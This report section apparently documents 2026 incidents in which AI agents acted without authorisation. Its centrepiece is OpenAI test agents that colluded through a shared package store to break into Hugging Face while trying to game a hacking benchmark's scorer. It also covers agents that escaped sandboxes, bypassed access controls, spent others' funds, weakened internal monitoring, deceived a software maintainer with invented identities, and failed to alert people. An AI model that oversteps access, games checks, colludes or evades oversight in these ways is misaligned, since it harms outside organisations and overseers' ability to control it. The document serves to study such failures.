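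The two teams disagree directly about remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work in the American payroll data, and by itself it reduced the difference only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson's team counted everyone in a job, while Lambert and Schindler counted new hires and job advertisements, and their data end in 2025. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. The European Central Bank, quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), considers the evidence insufficient to blame either AI or remote work specifically.

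The gap in young people's employment is a measured harm, but its cause is disputed. A longer-term fear is that companies that stop training beginners will run short of experienced staff and leave more decisions to AI, but this is a projection. A better test of the cause would compare companies that adopt AI with similar ones that don't. However, early adopters tend to differ from other companies in other ways, and some companies may stop hiring beginners because they expect to use AI later.

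## The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In most of the cases of direct harm above, each copy of a model worked separately for its own user. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, and no person had told them to attack an outside company.

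Hugging Face, the target, recorded the attack. OpenAI investigated it internally and published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

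### First signs, May to early July

The first signs came from ordinary office work during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a workaround and tried to break into Artifactory, a store from which OpenAI's agents install software packages. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note there asking any other agent to upload it. On 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

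By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to help them exploit a weakness in Artifactory and reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access, but agents were still leaving messages in Artifactory a month later. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

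On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. This time OpenAI discovered that someone had administrator access. It took the system offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and switched to a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased the old messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand what it meant. Tests resumed on 7 July. The model that later drove the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could leave notes and reach the internet, so it kept whatever it had learned from the messages after they were erased.

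### The test and the message board

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, other routes do not count. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests and gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for days. Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July as the start, and the earliest records they studied begin on the evening of 7 July.

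About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators base their claims about the agents' beliefs and aims on the reasoning that both models write out.

By the afternoon of 8 July some agents were again exchanging notes through Artifactory. Late that evening another agent, unaware of those notes, concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same place. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents used about half of these to share information or ideas, and a quarter to ask questions or make requests.

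If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents took part. But one agent was enough to start the board, and most of the other participants only had to come across it. Among so many agents, at least two had the idea, since the earlier notes had a separate origin.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But from reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Hundreds of them instead spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. This was a correlated failure, in which one misreading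 spread to hundreds of agents and nothing on the board corrected it.

### The attack, 10 to 13 July

On 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records, and asked the others for a login. The next morning another agent found logins that users had left exposed online, and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 of these logins, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked.

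Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data, including login details for the company's own systems. A second agent repeated the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents abandoned their other projects to join in. At about 16:00 UTC an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI calculates that the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters less than 13 hours after that. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

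More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this main phase quickly joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents participated in total, including those outside this group. On the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files were about Hugging Face.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By then or soon after, all eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. Activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

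### Detection and the three accounts

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had run from start to finish, but did not name the system's owner. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

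OpenAI discovered its role in the attack almost by accident. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents had by then broken into some of the company's research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins and learned that it had already cancelled two during its investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended and 24 days after its staff first traced a message board to ExploitGym.

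On 20 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. Five days later it stopped all training and running of the research model. Broader pauses followed in August and September.

The accounts of the attack differ on several points, partly because each party could see different things.

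| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | traces on the systems the agents attacked | its own systems and the agents' records | about 1,300 transcripts and the board's contents |
| The attacker | one AI agent system | agents running two models | about 700 agents out of 1,200 on the board |
| First activity | 9 July, outside Hugging Face's main systems | 8 July, when agents reached the internet | 8 July, when the message board began |
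| Main aim | to steal the test's solutions | to find the solutions | to learn how the scorer worked |

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions and refers to "the agent" throughout its summary. The attack probably looked like the work of one agent from outside, because many agents used the same stolen logins and worked through the same outside computer. Divided among 700 agents, the recovered actions average about 25 each. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face dates the first recovered action to 9 July but the entry into its production systems to 11 July. These dates are consistent, since the agents spent the first two days preparing.

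The disagreement about the agents' aim matters more. Agents looking for an answer key would stop once they had it, while agents trying to understand the scorer had reason to keep exploring, because almost any internal system might contain useful information. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour in which the most agents joined the attack. Most of these agents gave several reasons.

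| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% in solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not check this classification closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts are incomplete rather than wrong, since 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or past records. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to tamper with records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk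 and colleagues found small test alterations in about 7% of the transcripts.

According to all three accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to damage Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents still harmed the company directly by taking private data and changing a private code repository.

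### What many agents could do that one could not

Hugging Face found that most of the recovered actions failed, but one agent's success, shared on the board, was enough for all of them. One agent found the logins and the first weakness, another found the way to run commands, and hundreds of others could start from what they had found.

The agents also divided the work. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes on everything the agents on the board had tried, and the new agent took over as coordinator. It split the problem into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Those agents passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment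 that originated with this coordinator. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other coordinators emerged and assigned agents to separate parts of the company's systems.

The notes stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped running, so what those agents had learned was still available. Agents near the end of their budgets often wrote up what they had learned. On 19 July, after the attack, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had no connection to the original board and may never have run at the same time as the agents whose work they used.

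The most unusual contributions to the board came from agents that put their own tasks at risk. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never observe the scorer running. Some agents with little budget left therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that runs the scorer. Another agent tested a risky way of restarting its own environment and never reported back. That agent could not learn from its failure, but within ten minutes others had begun to post warnings on the board against repeating the test.

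Long-running agents recruited volunteers for such experiments and sometimes pressured them. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag by the forbidden route and expected the scorer to reject them anyway. One that still had a very large budget wrote before agreeing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

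Wijk and colleagues conclude that in many cases the group achieved "things even very long-lived agents could not have achieved on their own". For the scoring experiments this follows almost by definition, since a stopped agent cannot use what it finds out. For the other cases it is a judgement, because the investigators did not run comparable single agents. They also admit that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped. The group never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period the investigators studied.

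The agents also made mistakes that people make in large organisations. They overwrote one another's files despite requests to wait, and made confident but wrong predictions about when their environments would restart. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

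### Copies that understood each other

Karnofsky had assumed that copies would coordinate but had not explained how. The message board provides a partial explanation. Many messages were too short for an outsider to make much sense of, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared unspoken context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes within five hours of each other, apparently without contact.

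Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so coordination did not require identical weights. But OpenAI developed both models and probably trained them in similar ways, so the incident provides little evidence about whether models from rival developers would cooperate as readily.

The agents also had an unusually strong common interest. Each had its own task, but all expected the same kind of scorer, so a trick that worked for one would work for all, and an agent that helped the group mostly helped itself. This would not be true of copies working for opposing sides. The case shows that copies can coordinate when their tasks reward it, which is a weaker claim than Karnofsky's premise that they would side with one another against people.

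Before the attack, researchers had studied such behaviour mainly through theory and small experiments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, when systems with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, when their goals differ; and collusion, when they cooperate against people's wishes. The attack was large-scale collusion with a good deal of miscoordination. The collusion was hardly secret, since the agents posted mostly readable text on a system where OpenAI's staff had already noticed such messages twice.

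### Why the agents took part

Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of ExploitGym's tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

An agent with an impossible task can give up, report the problem or look for another route, and these agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that the longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and reach the board. Customers want agents to persist when a task is difficult but possible, and the model cannot be certain whether a task is possible.

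Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had been rewarded for breaking into parts of their environment to finish a task. Such probing became more frequent during at least one training run. OpenAI also trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks they applied this training to improvised channels. Agents on the board may likewise have treated requests from other agents as legitimate instructions.

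A critique republished in OODA Loop's *What Happened* blames the attack on the models' training. It argues that the models first built a message board during training, when nobody had asked them to practise hacking, and that OpenAI then kept training them on that behaviour. OpenAI's report largely supports this account. It is less clear how much of the attack this explains, because neither investigation included a comparable model trained without those experiences.

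The agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was out of scope. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could e-mail a researcher from a hacked account to request a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulation. Such restraint was rare. A more typical agent noted that the attack was outside its scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

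In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority. This may be the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes that agents will monitor each other. There were around 1,200 potential witnesses, but OpenAI learned of the attack from a monitoring alert and a phrase in another company's reply. The agents do not seem to have kept quiet to hide from people, since the investigators found only weak and rare signs of that.

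### How far to trust the findings

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI set the period they could study and agreed the seven questions with them. The May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the strength of its safeguards and the quality of its response were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh account might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

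The team's conclusions changed a lot as they got access to more records. On their first visit, which OpenAI had planned as the only one, they worked mainly from a selection of transcripts that later proved to contain about 30% of the relevant activity. They did not learn that agents had altered some of the records until the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a nearly complete set. To test how complete that set was, they took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents behind them, and found the agents for 99. On its own, one miss in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of the activity being missing, so the test supports their estimate that the set was more than 95% complete, but not a much higher estimate.

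A harder problem is that the team had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read most of the transcripts, because there were far too many for three people. These agents made errors that the team sometimes overlooked for days, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The team found no evidence that the model lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They also could not check whether the research model would do the same again, because OpenAI had locked it away and they could not run it.

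These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The numbers of agents and messages come from records that the team could cross-check, and Hugging Face's own traces confirm that the intrusion happened. Claims about motives depend much more on a model's reading of other models' reasoning. If that reading was too charitable, the agents may have thought about deceiving people more often than the results suggest. OpenAI's report only partly confirms the findings because it drew on the same inquiry.

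### A test gone wrong, or a sign of what is coming

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that required several rare conditions at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their instructions. The agents ran without the filters and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. In repeat tests, adding those instructions and the product's software could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions in the product would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. On this reading, the attack was an extreme form of cheating on a test, and the remedy is better tests and stronger sandboxes.

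The same report also supports a more worrying interpretation, calling the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation and warning that criminals will deliberately build such groups. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus expects similar incidents because nothing guarantees that future models will lack the abilities involved. Developers want these abilities, and companies are paying for agents that persist, find unexpected solutions and work well in teams.

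The conditions were also less rare than the word "outlier" suggests. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, in training runs unrelated to hacking. The combination OpenAI describes as unexpected had already produced an internet breach in May and an administrator-level breach in June. The July attack differed mainly in its scale and in targeting another company.

The attack is only indirect evidence about deployed systems, because all the agents in it were taking a test. Customers' agents work under more safeguards and usually have neither huge budgets nor a common scorer to defeat. But they are often given impossible tasks. The first agent in this incident was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open a link, which is a common problem in office work.

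OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it comes from preliminary experiments, and the number of copies still matters. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents in the test. If a hundredth of that share of deployed agents misbehaved when they met an impossible task, a company that ran into 100,000 such tasks would still have about 35 cases. This is only an illustration, since the 3.5% also reflects how many agents happened to find the board. If those 35 agents could also write to a shared store, the others could reuse one agent's success, and so could the next batch.

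The agents in July were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, because OpenAI had launched them itself and the models kept running on its computers. But the company did not constrain them for almost two weeks. It had the records it needed to catch the attack, including the agents' plans in readable form, but it had not assigned any person or system to read them in time. OpenAI now intends to monitor agents' reasoning more widely.

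## Other unauthorised actions by AI agents, June to November 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies and their testers reviewed old records and found that other agents had also acted without permission. By mid-October, OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several users also reported cases. The table groups the main cases by the setting in which the agents were working.

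| Case | Setting | Agents | Harm | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests, July | test | agents in 10 of 122 runs | none found; attacks on real people failed | AISI's security staff |
| Irregular's hacking test of OpenAI models | test | apparently one | break-in at a real website | Irregular |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations, and a fourth case | test | apparently one per case | user data taken, records deleted, malicious software installed | Anthropic |
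| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | test | one | payment with someone else's money | OpenAI, in September |
| Medicare statistics portal, June | training or test | one | non-public files opened | confirmed by Australia's prime minister |
| Hospital bed data, June | training or test | one | 24 years of data taken | OpenAI, months later |
| German coding wiki, from mid-May | training or test | many | over 15,000 edits | outside researchers; OpenAI reportedly knew |
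| Escape of 20 September | training | one | none reported | OpenAI |
| E-mail scripts, disclosed 18 November | training | one | none; the scripts never ran | OpenAI |
| Weakened monitoring, October | internal use | two, separately | less oversight | OpenAI |
| Meta's Muse | product, used by Meta's employees | several | private messages read | the employees |
| xAI's Grok Bot | customer use | two | none; access attempts failed | the customer |
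| OpenClaw and the gym | customer use | one | a stranger lost a place on a waiting list | the user |
| Google's Gemini and a nonprofit | unclear | more than one | attempted break-in | unclear |

### Tests that reached real people

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been running seven models on hacking tasks in simulated networks, 122 runs in all. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

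Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files to real people and left instructions for other people's AI coding tools to carry out.

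The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm. It says that several cases came close to causing harm, that avoiding it depended on vigilant people, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

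The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must have used Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of Sol's 35 and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These percentages are a poor guide to how often such actions would occur in the next test, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

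AISI accepts part of the blame. Some of its task descriptions were faulty and led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not succeed within the rules. It also hadn't told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. But in some runs agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

During tests by Irregular, a security company that examines OpenAI's models, a model broke into a real website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation, and then used login details it found to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) explains that Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The fictional company they were supposed to attack also happened to share its name with the real site's domain.

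Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. It did not name the developers publicly, but incidents involving Anthropic's models fit the description. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts Anthropic's July disclosure that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after someone left a third-party test environment connected to the internet.

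By September Anthropic had disclosed four cases, which Hindustan Times summarises. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before it stopped, and an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. The last two cases suggest that an agent may stop itself too late or fail to stop itself.

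Configuration errors don't explain every test case. On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the wallet's funds to complete a task. Forlini quotes the model's written reasoning, which included questions about whether it had permission and whether the payment was ethical. The reasoning also included the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen them.

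### Training and internal work

Several of OpenAI's agents broke rules while looking for public information. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that one had entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI also disclosed that month that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

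In another June case, a government website refused an agent's request for hospital statistics. The agent bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Like the model with the wallet, it had questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. Forlini reports that a second AI model, which graded the work, did not consistently object and marked some of the responses correct. Such grades can reinforce the bypassing of access controls, and OpenAI says it has since improved its grading. On 6 October, however, one of its AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

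The largest of these cases by number of actions began in mid-May, when OpenAI's agents started editing DseWiki, a German-language coding site. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that outside researchers had documented more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the case for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

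On 20 September an agent based on an internal OpenAI model escaped during a training session. On 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

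In October, two OpenAI agents doing internal coding work weakened parts of the system meant to detect misbehaviour, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

The e-mail case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, also arose in training. The agent's task was only to produce a document, according to *OpenAIs KI-Agent versucht, Mails an Dritte weiterzuleiten* (2026). After a reset of its context, it wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but says it is not certain, that this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If so, that training taught the model behaviour close to the attack it was meant to prevent.

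On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form they had been told not to submit, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026).

### Agents in ordinary products

AISI wrote after its July incident that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Profile reports that Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, disagrees and sees worrying signs in widespread use. So far, the evidence from ordinary products shows agents overreaching in smaller ways.

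Muse, Meta's AI agent, reminded a Meta employee to answer a private message in the encrypted app Signal. The employee, who had not knowingly given Muse access, learned from the reminder that it had been reading their Signal messages. Reuters found more than 24 internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by Muse, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called the events "isolated incidents" and blamed several of them on hallucination, meaning false statements by the model. Signal has since blocked screenshots of its app but considers this only a partial fix.

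NewCore, a security company, counted 31 attempts in five days by two of xAI's Grok Bot agents to open its employees' e-mail, calendars and other accounts. None of the attempts succeeded. One bot's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. NewCore sells protection for agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. According to the same news report that covered these attempts, Google's Gemini agents "were used" in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit organisation. The attempt would be misuse if a person directed the agents, which the wording does not make clear.

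Profile reports that in Australia, a personal agent called OpenClaw removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to make room for the agent's owner, who had not asked for this. The agent apologised but could not restore the stranger's place.

Many accidents in ordinary use involve no defiance. Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt reported accidents as 108 offline tests, each with a control version without the suspected cause. A program judged the result from the final state of the files and data rather than from the agent's own account. ITmedia's *本番DB削除、単位違いの送金……AIエージェントの“やらかし”108件の再現性をテスト* reports that the team reproduced the original damage in 96 tests, though some of these needed an older or weaker model or changes to the setup. Five current models repeated the mistakes up to about 30% of the time.

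Of the 108 tests, 62 involved no attacker. The agents overlooked ordinary traps, such as a test database that was also the live one, or a payment in the wrong unit. Among 72 tests that ended in real damage, the agent acted on the wrong target in 23, and in 21 it could take a serious step without any confirmation or limit. Repeating a rule such as "change nothing" in the user's instructions did not prevent most of the damage. Narrower permissions would probably help more than stricter instructions.

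### What the incident counts include

Shaffer Shane's think tank works on the Loss of Control Observatory, an AISI-supported project that has collected reports that users post on X since November 2025. The observatory records an incident when a model shows signs of deliberate deception, manipulation or getting around safety rules, so many of its cases would not meet the stricter definitions of loss of control. By late August it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, or about seven a day. The rate reached a record 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

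These figures can't be converted into rates of misbehaviour, because nobody knows how many tasks agents were given. If people gave agents 10 million tasks a day, the observatory's 11.3 incidents would be about one per million tasks. If users also posted only one incident in a thousand, the true rate would be about one per thousand tasks. Posts on X also leave out incidents that users never notice and those that happen in a developer's tests.

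The count can rise even if agents behave no worse, because more people may be using them or posting about them. In the middle of the record 30 days, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the admission probably made users more likely to notice and share odd behaviour. The observatory is better at showing the kinds of incident that occur than how often they occur.

Other counts have the same weakness. 80,000 Hours reports that by May METR had catalogued 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions, including an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR's own systems after crashing a server. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November, Bonta alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these cases public. His office says OpenAI admitted the figure. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues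 OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Without the total number of runs, these counts don't show how often such incidents happen.

Surveys add little evidence. Cross cites one by Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure includes suspected cases, and a single case is enough for a company with thousands of agents to be counted.

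### Measured rates

A controlled test has a known number of runs, so it can give a rate, but only for the conditions tested. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the real target later installs. The test took place in a simulation, with targets outside the permitted scope and OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off. The table compares the results with other measurements.

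| What the test measured | Results |
|---|---|
| Completed supply-chain attack outside the permitted scope, AISI | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 6.3%, GPT-5.5 none |
| Attempt to escape the sandbox, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 1.5%, Mythos 25% |
| Going beyond the authorised target, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| Serious flags in simulated internal coding tasks, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra 0.06%, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.13% |

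The escape rates come from Business Today's report on the system card for Opus 5.5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. The last two rows come from OpenAI's own tests, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports alongside AISI's finding. In the coding simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73.

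Astra did far worse than its predecessor in AISI's test but better in both of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's figures support its description of Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. But a model can respect a boundary it has been shown in one kind of task and still overstep in another. A developer that publishes only one of these results can make the same model look safe or dangerous, depending on which one it chooses.

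The AISI result needs some interpretation, because Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. When AISI clarified the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

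According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Its behaviour in the simulation would matter less if models could reliably tell simulations from the real world. But Transformer notes that AISI points to earlier incidents in which models from other developers acted in the real world after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. The OpenAI model in Irregular's test made a similar mistake.

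The rates in the table differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because the tests differ. AISI and Anthropic look for the conditions in which a model misbehaves, while OpenAI's simulation imitates its employees' normal coding work. The simulation is the better guide to ordinary use, but it covers only one company's tasks and counts only what the monitor flags. It also provides little evidence about the rare, very hard tasks on which several of the real incidents began. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

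### Loss of control or poor controls?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, says that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening". According to Hindustan Times, he was referring mainly to the agents that attacked Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's computing systems. He warns that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.

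Despite these events, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, who is joining Berkeley, still don't think people are losing control of AI. They argue that the agents were trying to complete assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence the agents had lasting goals of their own. In 2025 they had argued that control of AI would depend largely on the institutions that use it. The Indian Express reports that they have since revised some of their assumptions, because companies applied basic controls less well than they had expected and agents have become better at exploiting weaknesses in their environments.

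Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" imply intentions that the behaviour does not establish. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, thinks such language is also convenient for companies, which describe a system as autonomous when it does something spectacular and as a tool when a user suffers ordinary harm. She says both descriptions shift responsibility away from the company.

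The cases mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Irregular's test and Anthropic's breaches began with configuration errors, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and removed the filters, and no agent is known to have kept running after its operator tried to stop it. None of these cases is a loss of control in the strict sense, but many are in the wider sense, because the operators had failed to constrain the agents, sometimes without knowing it for months.

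But poor controls don't explain the agents' choices. The model with the wallet and the one that took the hospital data both wrote down doubts about what they were doing and continued anyway. Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a real maintainer without being told to deceive anyone. A better sandbox would have prevented the consequences, but the models would still have been disposed to act this way in other environments.

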